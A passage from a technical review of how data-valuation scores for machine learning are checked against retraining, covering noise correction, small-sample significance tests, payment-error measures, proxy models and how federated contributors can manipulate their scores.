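| WikiText-2 articles, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| QNLI questions, fine-tuned BERT | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The language models probably have lower ratios because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which removes much of the randomness of starting from scratch.

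Training more coalitions doesn't remove the attenuation from training noise. With the CIFAR-10 noise ratio, even a perfect method would have a correlation of only 0.77 with five seeds and 0.48 with one. Comparing two methods on the same reference is fairly safe, because attenuation lowers both correlations by about the same factor. Comparing results between papers is less safe, since correlations of 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.58 on WikiText-2 could come from equally accurate methods.

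Error bars often leave out training noise. Li and colleagues reported an LDS of 0.343 ± 0.012 for their LoRIF method on GPT-2-small, and calculated the interval by resampling the test texts. This doesn't capture noise in the retrained models, because the same models are used for every text. If their noise ratio was 0.39, as in Vary and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, the five-seed correction would raise the score by 0.013, slightly more than the reported margin.

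A team can estimate the noise ratio λ from two independent references. They share the same signal but have independent noise, so their correlation is 1/(1 + λ) if each uses one seed. The correlations for single photographs in *Data Banzhaf* imply ratios of about 25 for Shapley values and 1,000 for leave-one-out values. The formula is for Pearson correlation, so these figures indicate only the rough scale of the noise. For a perfect method to reach a correlation of 0.9, the reference would need more than 100 seeds for Shapley values and more than 4,000 for leave-one-out values. The reliability of 0.80 for data composition implies a noise ratio of only 0.25, so one or two seeds are enough.

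In federated learning, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared the multi-round scores with full retraining and found average correlations of 0.966 to 0.996. Correlations this high mean that the variance of the noise was probably not much more than 7% of the variance between the contributors' true values, unless the scores and the reference shared some of their noise. However, their contributors held different classes of images, which makes true values easier to tell apart.

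The LDS also depends on how alike the contributors are. Random halves of 50,000 photographs are very similar, so their expected utilities differ little. Coalitions of whole hospitals can differ more. Suppose that ten hospitals hold 5,000 records each, that the effects of records add up, and that the hospital a record came from explains 0.1% of the variance in those effects. The variance between coalitions is then about six times the variance between random halves of the records, and a noise ratio of 3.43 falls to 0.57. If the hospital explains nothing, because every hospital has a random sample of the same patients, the ratio stays at 3.43.

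### The correction step by step

To correct an LDS for training noise, one needs at least two seeds per coalition:

1. Train R models on each of M coalitions, using different seeds, and record the utilities.
2. For each coalition, calculate the average utility and the variance between its seeds.
3. Average these variances over the coalitions. This is the estimated noise variance.
4. Calculate the variance of the coalitions' average utilities and subtract the noise variance divided by R. The rest is the estimated signal variance.
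5. Calculate the covariance between the average utilities and the summed scores. Divide it by the standard deviation of the summed scores and by the square root of the signal variance.

Here is an invented example with two seeds:

| Coalition | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average | Variance between seeds | Summed score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70 | 74 | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 75 | 77 | 76 | 2 | 27 |
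| 3 | 78 | 74 | 76 | 8 | 21 |
| 4 | 79 | 81 | 80 | 2 | 28 |

The noise variance is 5, the average of 8, 2, 8 and 2. The averages have a variance of 10.67, and subtracting 5/2 leaves a signal variance of 8.17. The uncorrected Pearson correlation between averages and scores is 0.80. Multiplying it by √(10.67/8.17) gives a corrected correlation of 0.91.

The result is a Pearson correlation, whereas the LDS is normally a Spearman correlation. If the utilities and summed scores follow a joint normal distribution, one can convert between them with

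$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\right)$$

If two variables are jointly normal, a Pearson correlation of 0.60 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.58. Across 220 combinations of dataset, attribution method and number of seeds, the difference between the two correlations was within 0.006 of what normal distributions would give.

The correction's main benefit is that the check needs fewer training runs. Without it, a team that can train a fixed number of models has to choose between more seeds, which reduce attenuation, and more coalitions, which reduce chance error. Under the best compromise, Vary and colleagues' error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of models, so halving it takes eight times as many. The correction improves the rate to the square root, so halving the bound takes four times as many. On CIFAR-10, two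 seeds with the correction left much less bias than 20 seeds without it.

Applying the formula for R = 5 to the corrected correlation can also reproduce the conventional five-seed score, including its attenuation. With two seeds per coalition, this was as accurate as ordinary five-seed averaging and needed 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer models. For ten hospitals, training two seeds for each of the 252 coalitions of five takes 504 runs, instead of 1,260 with five seeds.

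The correction is unreliable when the signal is weak. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applies Spearman's original version, which adjusts for noise in both quantities, to two measures of how difficult training images are. With reliabilities estimated from two seeds, the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude for 70 of 100 image classes and reached 24,000 in one class. This happens because the formula divides by an estimated reliability, which can be close to zero by chance.

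Vary and colleagues' version corrects only for noise in the retrained models. The basic algorithm returns zero if the estimated signal variance isn't positive, and it clips corrected correlations to between −1 and 1. In their experiments, they also never let the signal variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance, so the correction could at most double a correlation. These limits prevent absurd results but can hide a failed correction. A corrected correlation of exactly 1 is more likely to come from having too few models than from a perfect method. It helps to publish the uncorrected correlation and the noise ratio as well.

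Scores are also noisy, because most attribution methods give different results for models trained with different seeds. Averaging scores over several models reduces this noise, and a similar formula predicts how much the correlation will rise. If c is the ratio of noise to signal in the summed scores, averaging over E models instead of K multiplies the correlation by √((1 + c/K)/(1 + c/E)). With c = 1, a correlation of 0.50 from two models should rise to 0.58 with ten. Forecasts from two models were mostly within 0.008 of the measured correlation.

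But this forecast describes scores that nobody has computed. If a federation pays its members according to scores from a single model, the noise in those scores affects the payments, so the relevant correlation is the one without the forecast. Correcting for noise in the reference is different, because that noise never affects the payments.

### Too few coalitions

Spearman correlation has another bias, which depends on the number of coalitions M and remains even without training noise. A coalition's rank comes from comparing it with all the others. The Spearman formula multiplies each coalition's rank by utility with its rank by summed score, so it combines pairs of comparisons. In one of every M − 1 of these pairs, both comparisons are with the same other coalition, and these pairs measure Kendall correlation instead. For M independently drawn coalitions, the average result is

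$$\frac{(M-2)\,\rho + 3\tau}{M+1}$$

where ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ the true Kendall correlation. Kendall correlations are usually closer to zero, so a small sample tends to understate the Spearman correlation. Solving for ρ gives an unbiased estimate, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{M-2}$$

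Suppose ten coalitions give a Spearman correlation of 0.60 and a Kendall correlation of 0.45, both averaged over many test cases. The corrected Spearman correlation is (11 × 0.60 − 3 × 0.45)/8 = 0.66. With 100 coalitions and the same two correlations, the corrected value would be 0.605, so the correction hardly matters for large samples.

On CIFAR-10, 32 coalitions with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it. With four coalitions, the error was 3.2% of the reference score. These results average over 2,000 test photographs, which removes most of the chance variation and leaves bias as the main error. A federation with one validation set and one utility has only one correlation. With ten coalitions, chance moves a correlation of 0.6 by about 0.25 in either direction, so removing a bias of 0.06 helps little.

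### Why a handful of contributors strains the assumptions

The corrections rely on several assumptions that are reasonable for random halves of 50,000 records but much less so for a few hospitals.

Hoeffding's formula assumes that the coalitions are independent draws from a very large population, but ten hospitals can form only 252 coalitions of five. If a team trains a model on every one, there is no sampling error, and the ordinary Spearman correlation is exact for those coalitions. For a sample drawn without replacement from a fixed set of P coalitions, Vary and colleagues multiply the corrected value by P − 2, add three times the Kendall correlation, and divide by P + 1. This gives the ordinary Spearman correlation when the sample includes the whole set.

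The correction is less suited to correlations over the contributors themselves. The ten hospitals are usually the only ones that matter, not a sample from a larger population, and their Shapley values aren't independent because they must add up to the total gain. The corrected value is right on average over many samples, but it can hide a real mistake in a single small ranking. Contributors D to H, with E and F swapped, had a Spearman correlation of 0.9 and a Kendall correlation of 0.8, so the corrected value is (6 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.8)/3 = 1. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking always gives a corrected value of exactly 1, whatever the number of contributors. With three hospitals, the corrected value can only be 1 or −1.

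The formula also assumes there are no ties, but contributors with the same data have tied Shapley values, and accuracies on a small test set often tie as well.

The conversion between Pearson and Spearman correlation requires roughly normal distributions. A sum over 25,000 record scores is often close to normal, but a sum over five hospital scores may not be. If one hospital holds most of the useful data, the utilities form two clusters, coalitions with that hospital and coalitions without it. Reporting the corrected Pearson correlation avoids the conversion, but with two clusters it mostly shows whether the method gave that hospital a high score.

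The noise correction can work with few contributors if there are enough coalitions and seeds to estimate both variances. One could also apply it to reference Shapley values by calculating a full set of values for each seed and treating the contributors as the data points. The Shapley values of hospitals A, B and C are 11, 11 and 10, which have a variance of only 0.33. If each model has a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise that affects their order has a variance of 0.5, so the noise ratio is 1.5, compared with about 0.05 for their leave-one-out values. Three contributors are far too few to estimate such ratios from the data, and Vary and colleagues tested the method only on coalitions of records.

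### When scores and reference share a run

The correction for attenuation assumes that the noise in the scores is unrelated to the noise in the reference. If the scores and the reference come from the same training run, or from runs with the same seed, the noise can push them in the same direction and make the correlation too high.

Suppose a seed happens to place many of hospital A's records at a favourable point in training. Wang and colleagues' In-Run Data Shapley computes scores from the actual batches of one run, so A gets extra credit. If the reference models use the same seed and data order, A's data may look unusually useful there too. The method then seems to agree with retraining, but part of that agreement comes from where the seed placed A's records and would disappear with another seed.

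The effect can be large. A method that exactly reproduced the utilities from one set of training runs, noise included, would have a correlation of 1 with those runs. At the CIFAR-10 noise ratio of 3.43, its correlation would be only 0.48 with the expected utilities and 0.23 with a new set of single-seed runs. Correcting for attenuation makes the problem worse, because it divides a covariance that is already too high by a smaller number.

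Scores fitted to retrained models can have the same problem. KernelSHAP and the trees in SurrogateSHAP are fitted to sampled utilities, and if those utilities come from real training runs, the scores also fit some of the training noise. Testing the scores on the same runs then counts this fitted noise as accuracy. The test should use different coalitions and different seeds, since a seed can affect many coalitions in a similar way.

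Shared noise is harmless if a seed raises the utility of every coalition by the same amount, because the correlation doesn't change. Vary and colleagues used the same seeds for all coalitions in the WikiText-2 experiment, and subtracted each seed's average utility over the coalitions before estimating the noise variance.

The simplest protection is to compute the scores with one group of seeds and the reference with another. A team that has already used the same seeds for both can retrain some coalitions with new ones. If the scores correlate clearly better with the old runs than with the new runs, they probably share noise with the old runs. This protection doesn't suit scores that value data for one released model, because those scores should include the effects of randomness in that model's training run.

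## Reading a rank correlation without being misled

Training noise usually lowers a correlation, and Vary and colleagues' correction can make up for that. Other faults raise the correlation, or leave it high even when payments based on the scores would go to the wrong people. Training with more seeds doesn't remove these faults.

### Few contributors

There are 24 ways to rank four hospitals, so a score that ranks them at random agrees perfectly with the retrained reference 1 time in 24. Someone who tries five such scores has a 19% chance that at least one reaches a rank correlation of 1.

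A significance test gives the probability that a random ranking would correlate at least as strongly as the observed one. By convention, a result is significant if that probability is 5% or less. A two-sided test counts strong negative correlations as well as strong positive ones. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* lists the correlations needed:

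| Contributors | Possible rankings | Correlation needed, two-sided 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 24 | none is high enough |
| 5 | 120 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.886 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 0.700 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 0.587 |
| 22 | about 10²¹ | 0.425 |

The earlier example of contributors D to H had a correlation of 0.9, which looks excellent but isn't significant with five contributors.

A one-sided test counts only positive correlations as evidence. With four contributors, a perfect match then passes at the 5% level, because a random ranking would match perfectly with probability 1/24, or 4.2%. Using a one-sided test is reasonable if the team chose it before seeing the results, since they aren't looking for a reversed ranking.

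With so few contributors, one can calculate the probability exactly with a *permutation test*. For D to H, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the correlation between the scores and the reference values, which is 0.9.
2. Keep the reference values in place and list every order in which the five scores could be assigned to the contributors. There are 120.
3. Calculate the correlation for each order.
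4. Count the orders with a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.9. One order gives 1, four give 0.9, and their five mirror images give −1 or −0.9.
5. Divide by the number of orders. The result is 10/120, or 8.3%.

XYZ Homework's *Rank Randomization for Association*, adapted from David Lane's statistics textbook, works through the same case by hand. In Python it takes a few lines:

```python
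from itertools import permutations
from scipy.stats import spearmanr

reference = [10, 8, 6, 4, 2]
scores = [0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0]
observed = spearmanr(reference, scores).statistic
shuffled = [spearmanr(reference, p).statistic for p in permutations(scores)]
p_value = sum(abs(r) >= abs(observed) - 1e-9 for r in shuffled) / len(shuffled)
```

With more than about nine contributors, a random sample of 10,000 orders is enough. Statistical software often computes its default p-value with a formula for large samples. In an example with seven pairs and a correlation of 0.70, SciPy's *Spearman correlation coefficient* gives a one-sided probability of 0.040 by the formula and 0.046 by the exact test.

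The LDS has the same problem. Ten hospitals form 252 coalitions of five, but all 252 summed scores come from the same ten numbers. A valid test therefore shuffles the ten scores among the hospitals and recalculates the LDS each time. Shuffling the 252 sums would treat them as independent and make weak evidence look very strong.

Passing the significance test only rules out a random ranking. With nine contributors and a correlation of 0.70, the squared rank differences add up to 36, so a typical contributor is two places from its rank under retraining. Repeating the check helps more than a lower p-value from one small group. For example, a team can divide the data among contributors in several independent ways and retrain for each. A random score would rank four contributors perfectly in three independent tests only once in 13,824 tries. For the same reason, the nine-contributor correlations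 from Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, which average ten runs, are better evidence than a single correlation over nine points.

### One dominant contributor

Suppose hospital J, one of ten, holds most of the useful data, so every coalition with J trains a better model than any coalition without it. A method gives J a very high score and puts the other nine in random order. Its LDS on coalitions of five will be about 0.75.

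To see why, express each coalition's rank as a position between 0 and 1. Exactly half the coalitions of five contain J, and they fill the upper half of both rankings, by utility and by summed score. The position in either ranking is therefore

$$\text{position} = \tfrac12 b + \tfrac12 u$$

where b is 1 if the coalition contains J and 0 otherwise, and u is its position within its own half, also between 0 and 1. The two rankings share b, but their values of u are unrelated on average because the method orders the other hospitals at random. Since b has a variance of 1/4, the covariance between the two positions is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Positions spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 1/12. The correlation is then (1/16)/(1/12) = 0.75.

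If a share p of the coalitions contains J, the same calculation gives 3p(1 − p). For coalitions of nine out of ten hospitals, p is 0.9 and the correlation is only 0.27. Finding J therefore raises a method's correlation most when the coalitions are half-size, which is the most popular choice.

Any skill at ordering the other hospitals adds surprisingly little. If the correlation within each half is r, then

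$$\text{LDS} = 0.75 + 0.25\,r$$

Even a method that orders the other coalitions exactly backwards within each half gets an LDS of 0.5. An LDS of 0.80 implies a correlation of only 0.2 within the halves (4 × 0.80 − 3).

A significance test that treats the 252 coalitions as independent is misleading here. It would put the probability of getting an LDS of about 0.75 by chance at far less than one in a million. But a method that gives most of the credit to one hospital picked at random has a 10% chance of picking J, and then its LDS is about 0.75.

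The Spearman correlation over the ten contributors themselves is less misleading. It averages 3/(n + 1), or 0.27, for a method that ranks J correctly and the other nine at random. The Pearson correlation is much more misleading. If J is worth 60 points and the others 1 to 9 points, a method that gives J the correct score and shuffles the other nine values has an average Pearson correlation of 0.98.

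The remedy is to plot the utilities. If they form two clusters, one should calculate the correlation separately for coalitions with and without the dominant contributor, or retrain models only on coalitions of the other nine hospitals.

### Ranks and amounts

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example in which three contributors split $10,000 in proportion to their scores. Scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97 pay $100, $200 and $9,700. Scores of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 pay $3,200, $3,300 and $3,500. The two sets of scores have a Spearman correlation of 1, but switching from the first to the second moves $6,200 from the third contributor to the other two.

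Contributors D to H, with their correlation of 0.9, show how a good ranking can pay badly:

| Contributor | Pay by retrained values | Pay by cheap scores | Equal split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | $3,333 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| E | $2,667 | $1,333 | $2,000 |
| F | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| G | $1,333 | $667 | $2,000 |
| H | $667 | $0 | $2,000 |

Paying by the low-compute scores sends $2,667 to the wrong contributor, compared with $2,000 under an equal split, so the group would do better to pay everyone the same.

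A measure of payment error should therefore accompany the correlation. The most direct one is the misdirected share. If s_i is the share of the money that contributor i gets and s_i* is its share by the retrained values, then

$$\text{misdirected share} = \tfrac12 \sum_i |s_i - s_i^*|$$

This is 27% for the low-compute scores and 20% for the equal split. The largest error for a single contributor is also worth reporting, because that contributor is the most likely to complain or leave. The largest error here is D's overpayment of $2,667. If some values are negative, the team has to decide how to turn them into shares before calculating either number.

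Heidari and colleagues use the *relative error*, the Euclidean distance between the scores and the reference values divided by the length of the vector of reference values. After the scores are scaled to the same total, it is 0.63 for the low-compute scores of D to H and 0.43 for the equal split. In their news experiment with eight groups of data, they estimated Shapley values from 128 of the 256 coalitions. Even with half of the coalitions retrained, the most accurate method, KernelSHAP, had a median relative error of 0.12. Five other methods had errors between 0.33 and 0.37.

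The *cosine distance*, which Liu and colleagues report, can hide large errors. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of values, so it is small whenever all the contributors have similar values. Hospitals A, B and C have Shapley values of 11, 11 and 10. A method that scored them 10, 10 and 11 would reverse their ranking, yet its cosine distance would be only 0.004.

The rescaled distance that Jaramillo Velez and colleagues use can also miss large differences in pay. The scores (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) and (0, 0, 1) both become (0, 0, 3) after rescaling, so the distance between them is zero. If $10,000 were split in proportion to the scores, the third contributor would get $3,400 under the first set and $10,000 under the second.

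### Easy tests and missing baselines

A correlation depends on how much the contributors' true values differ as well as on how accurate the method is. Suppose a method's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the true values have a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected Pearson correlation is 1/√(1 + 1/9), or 0.95. If their standard deviation is 1 point, the expected correlation falls to 0.71, and if it is half a point, to 0.45, even though the method is equally accurate.

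Researchers often build large differences into their tests. In one of Liu and colleagues' settings, two contributors had 10% of a pool of digit images, two had 15%, and so on up to 30%, so the largest had three times as much data as the smallest. In another, the share of wrong labels rose in steps from 0% to 20%. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues varied the share of randomised labels from 0% to 100% across nine contributors to test whether weighting contributors by their scores improves the joint model.

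These are sensible first tests, since a method that can't tell clean labels from random ones is useless. But a high correlation on them shows only that the method can detect differences that large, and ten hospitals with competent staff and ordinary patients will differ much less.

A score that ranks contributors well when they differ in one way may not do so when they differ in another. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) compared several scores for federated learning. One of them, CGSV, correlated strongly with the measure it was checked against when contributors to a CIFAR-10 model held different amounts of data, but the correlation collapsed when contributors to a CIFAR-100 model held very different mixes of classes.

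Trivial baselines show how hard a test is. When contributors differ only in size, ranking them by number of records needs no model and should be close to perfect, so a sophisticated method that reaches 0.95 has added nothing. At least three baselines are nearly free:

- the number of records each contributor holds;
- the utility of a model trained on each contributor's data alone;
- an equal score for everyone, for checks that measure amounts.

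Simple baselines can also have an LDS above zero for generative models. In Lu and colleagues' test with 258 artists, the average beauty score had an LDS of 15% on coalitions of a quarter of the artists and 3% on coalitions of three quarters. TRAK and leave-one-out did no better than chance on half-size coalitions of the same artists. For the 20 labelers, a baseline that compares images with the neural network CLIP had an LDS of 19% with the Inception Score on the smallest coalitions. SurrogateSHAP's 39% for the artists at half size is therefore a real improvement over simple methods, but a smaller one than a comparison with zero would suggest.

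To find out whether a method measures more than how much data each contributor supplied, a team can test it on contributors with equal numbers of records. If that's impossible, the team can compare value per record instead of total value.

### The wrong yardstick

Some papers report high correlations without retraining any coalition. The gradient-entropy study compared its scores with the accuracy of each contributor's stand-alone model, and one of its methods had a correlation above 0.95 on nearly all its uneven divisions of CIFAR-10. Stand-alone accuracy is the utility of a coalition of one, so it can't show whether two contributors duplicate each other. It ranks hospital C below A and B, although losing C would hurt the group most.

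Other papers compare a new approximation with an established one, such as the multi-round Shapley value in federated learning. The two may agree because they share the same errors. For example, both Fair-Private and the multi-round score test models rebuilt from the same updates. On three of Jaramillo Velez and colleagues' four image collections, Fair-Private's correlation with the multi-round values was 0.07 to 0.11 higher than with the retrained values.

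Suppose a method has a correlation of a with an approximation, and the approximation has a correlation of b with retraining on the same contributors. The method's own correlation with retraining must then lie between

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If both correlations are 0.9, the method's correlation with retraining is between 0.62 and 1. If both are 0.7, it is between −0.02 and 1, so it may not even be positive. The formula also applies to Spearman correlations, since they are Pearson correlations of ranks.

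Retraining a smaller model than the one the contributors will sell is a better check, but it assumes that data affect small and large models alike. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models of several sizes on ten different training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by data selection methods, and measured each model's loss on six test sets. They checked whether the small models' losses rose and fell across the ten training sets in the same way as those of a model with 760 million weights.

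Models with 57 million weights, trained with 175 times less compute, mostly tracked the large model closely. On two tasks, small models tracked the large one even though their answers were no better than guesses. The smallest models, with 40 million weights and 370 times less compute, correlated poorly with the large model on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, but well on the other four.

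This supports using proxies, within limits. Ranking ten training sets that each come from a single source, such as Wikipedia, is easier than ranking ten similar publishers, because training on different sources gives very different models. Small models also did worse at choosing data. When Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to select training data for the large model, the benefit held up only until the proxy's compute fell to a quarter of the large model's. How small a proxy can be therefore depends on the decision and the test cases.

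A team that uses a proxy can check it by training the full-size model on a few coalitions, ideally including some for which the proxy predicts clearly different utilities and some for which it predicts similar ones. If the team can't do even a few such runs, it should describe its correlations as agreement with the proxy.

### A data-pricing study from April 2026

In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to price language-model training data. Their work has several of these faults, and they are unusually open about them. The price is a base rate per token, raised by a quality premium that combines four scores: text quality, leave-one-out gain, influence functions and Shapley values.

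They tested the scores on three public datasets, of general instructions, school mathematics and Python code. They took 12 training examples from each dataset and divided them among four sources, so each source held about three. They argued that retraining a language model would take too much compute, so they used a logistic regression. It turns a text into 256 numbers by using a hash function to assign each word to one of 256 slots, then learns to distinguish texts in the target domain from other texts. Each test set had 12 examples.

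The reference was the leave-one-out gain measured with this logistic regression. The average Spearman correlations with it were:

| Score | Average correlation | Range over the three domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out gain of the proxy | 0.986 | 0.979 to 1.000 |
| Combined score, fixed weights | 0.483 | 0.168 to 0.727 |
| Number of rows | 0.203 | −0.741 to 0.888 |
| Shapley value of the proxy | −0.042 | −0.315 to 0.448 |
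| Influence functions | −0.932 | −0.979 to −0.881 |

Both sets of leave-one-out gains behind the 0.986 correlation come from the same utility function. Xu and colleagues say that the correlation measures internal consistency and is not independent evidence about a language model. They also call all their correlations descriptive. To learn whether the scores predict the value of data for a language model, they would have to fine-tune one on all the sources, then repeat the fine-tuning without each source in turn.

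Four sources can't produce a correlation of 0.979, because without ties the Spearman correlation of four items is always a multiple of 0.2. A ranking of twelve items can produce it, so each domain's ranking probably covers the sources of all three domains. With twelve sources, a correlation of 0.986 is far too high to be chance, but statistical significance doesn't correct flaws in the measure the scores are compared against.

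The influence scores probably have the wrong sign. Xu and colleagues define influence as the change in validation loss when an example gets more weight, so a helpful example has a negative influence. A source with a high leave-one-out gain should then have a strongly negative influence, and accurate influence scores would correlate with the gain at close to −1. The paper instead attributes the correlation of −0.93 to the tiny sample and an unreliable curvature estimate, but those problems would normally push a correlation towards zero. If the code added the influence scores to the combined score without reversing their sign, that would also help explain why the combined score did so much worse than the leave-one-out gain alone.

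The result for the number of rows is suspicious for a different reason. If the twelve examples were split evenly among the four sources, each source has three rows, so they all tie and the correlation is undefined. Values from −0.741 to 0.888 would then reflect only the order in which the software listed the tied sources. Giving tied sources their average rank prevents this.

The Shapley value's result of −0.042 isn't evidence against Shapley values, because the reference measured leave-one-out gains.

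### When a ranking is enough

Many decisions need only the order of the contributors, not the size of their scores. A federation that has time to audit two hospitals for labelling errors only needs to know which two to visit. Choosing which contracts to review first, or awarding a fixed prize to the best contributor, also requires only a ranking. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues defend rank correlation by saying that order is often more relevant than the size of the scores when the aim is to find the most and least valuable contributors.

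*SCARV* (2026), which concerns rankings of single training texts, names two more such uses: selecting a subset of the data and finding suspicious examples. It also separates agreement with a reference, stability between seeds, and usefulness for selection, which a single correlation can blur together. In its tests, taking the median score over five seeds made rankings much more stable. For one loss-based score, the average Spearman correlation between repeated rankings rose from 0.60 to 0.84 on one dataset and from 0.33 to 0.63 on another. Agreement with leave-one-out values did not reliably improve, and even a perfectly stable ranking can be wrong.

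Even for these decisions, a correlation over the whole ranking may be the wrong summary. If the federation will audit two hospitals, it should measure how often the method's bottom two match the reference's bottom two. Here too, some matches will occur by chance. In Xu and colleagues' study, the top two sources ranked by Shapley value and the top two ranked by number of rows each included, on average, 16.7% of the true top two, the same as picking two of the twelve sources at random.

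Hospitals A and B have the highest Shapley values but nearly the same data, so keeping them is worse than keeping A and C. To choose which group to keep, a federation would therefore have to retrain the model on each shortlisted combination.

We need to know how much each contributor's data is worth, not just its rank, to divide revenue, to pay only contributors whose value exceeds a threshold, or to decide whether a dataset is worth its price. A buyer who knows that a dataset ranks third out of ten still doesn't know whether to pay $3,000 for it.

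### A checklist for a reported correlation

1. Count the contributors. With fewer than ten, run the exact permutation test by shuffling scores among contributors, even if the reported number is an LDS.
2. Find out how many methods and settings the team tried before reporting the best one.
3. Plot the utilities. If one contributor splits them into two clusters, calculate the correlation within each cluster.
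4. If money depends on the scores, calculate the misdirected share and compare it with that of an equal split.
5. Look at the spread of the reference values, and at whether the team planted the differences between contributors.
6. Compare the method with rankings by dataset size and by stand-alone utility.
7. Identify the yardstick. It should come from models retrained on coalitions, with different seeds from those behind the scores.
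8. If the retrained models are smaller than the real one, look for at least a few full-size runs.
9. Check how the software handled ties, and whether a high score means helpful or harmful.

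## Whether the scores survive once payment depends on them

The correlations in earlier sections come from tests in which nobody had a stake in the scores. Once payment depends on the scores, contributors gain by raising their own, and a developer who shares revenue gains if credit moves to data it doesn't have to pay for. Both control some of the inputs to the calculation, so a method that matched retraining closely in a test may match it much less closely once payments begin.

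### Contributors who tamper with the retraining

A federation's server holds no data, so it can retrain a coalition's model only if the members train on exactly the data it asks for. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the server can't easily check that they do. The joint model is already finished when the valuation starts, so a contributor who cheats at this stage doesn't harm it.

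In their set-up, each contributor holds several blocks of data. The blocks are the players in the Shapley formula, and a contributor's score is the sum over its blocks. As a result, a contributor's score can fall when a coalition containing some of its own blocks does better. Owners R and T from the earlier example hold two interchangeable batches each, and one, two, three and four batches give 16, 24, 28 and 30 points. The formula lowers R's score by a sixth of a point for every point reached by a coalition of one R batch and both T batches. There are two such coalitions, and with honest training each reaches 28. If R trains badly in those two runs and each reaches only 22, R's score rises from 15 to 17 and T's falls from 15 to 13, while the joint model still scores 30.

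Zheng and colleagues simulated this with three contributors, who held 11 or 12 blocks between them. In each of 90 runs, one random contributor cheated. They tested federations whose members held different records, different variables about the same records, or a mixture. The cheater's score rose by:

| Formula | Different records | Different variables | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
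| Banzhaf | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Beta Shapley, which favours small coalitions | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out percentages are enormous because the honest values were close to zero. In the first column, the score rose from about 0.004 to about 2. Under the Shapley value, the total is fixed, so the cheater's gain came entirely out of the other contributors' scores. Cheating also led to worse choices of data. With different records, a model trained on the two blocks with the highest Shapley values was 89.9% accurate when everybody was honest and 83.5% accurate when one contributor cheated.

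Zheng and colleagues propose *Truth-Shapley* as a remedy. It scores each contributor from coalitions in which every contributor includes all its data or none, then divides that score among the contributor's blocks. A better result from any coalition that includes R now raises R's score, so R would lower its own score by spoiling a run. The zeros in the table follow from the definition, because the simulated cheater had nothing left to gain and trained honestly. The proof assumes that each contributor believes its own data give the best model it could produce, so a hospital that obtains better scans after the joint training could still slip them into the valuation runs.

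For whole contributors, Truth-Shapley is the same as group Shapley, so it again rewards an owner who registers as several parties. Lee and colleagues' faithful value removes that reward by adding up the values of single records, but a cheater can inflate such sums by tampering with training runs. The better choice depends on who does the training. A group of ten hospitals can hardly register a fake eleventh, but each hospital runs its own training and could tamper with it, so group Shapley is safer for them. In pooled training, one party holds all the data and runs every coalition, so contributors can't tamper with the runs and the faithful value is safer.

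### Contributors who shape their updates

Scores computed from a single federated run need no retraining, but they depend on updates that each contributor controls. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, simulated ten contributors who trained image classifiers together. Each held about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. The server scored the contributors with the federated Shapley value. The lowest-scoring contributor then added a few artificial images of classes it lacked, tuned to make its updates resemble the joint model's recent progress.

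Across nine combinations of dataset and network, this contributor rose from tenth place to between second and seventh. The joint model's accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, with changes ranging from −4.4 to +7.1. Where accuracy rose, the contributor may have deserved some of its higher score, though not because of the data it was supposed to be paid for. Where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, the contributor still rose to seventh.

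Some of the change in rank may be noise. In one setting, a contributor who mislabelled its images also rose from tenth to seventh, while accuracy fell by 13 points. But the artificial images raised the rank in all nine settings, which noise is unlikely to explain. Contributors who already ranked high gained much less, because they had fewer gaps to fill.

A standard filter that discards unusual updates almost never caught the manipulator, which had designed its updates to look normal. The filter's precision and recall were at most 0.02, compared with 0.10 for picking one contributor at random in each round.

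A contributor who knows the test cases can raise its score more. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) gave one of five contributors the server's whole test set and everyone else's updates. On census data, that contributor raised its GTG-Shapley score by 236% when the contributors' data were alike and by 39% when they differed. These are strong assumptions, which Pejo and colleagues describe as a worst case. They also argue that the contributor deserves its higher score because the manipulated update lowers the joint model's loss. That would be true if the improvement carried over to new cases, but it may not, because the contributor fitted its update to the cases used for scoring.

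An attacker needed only 1% to 3% of the test set to lower a rival's score, but the attacker's own score fell by more. Repeating the attack also raised the joint model's loss enough that anyone monitoring it would notice.

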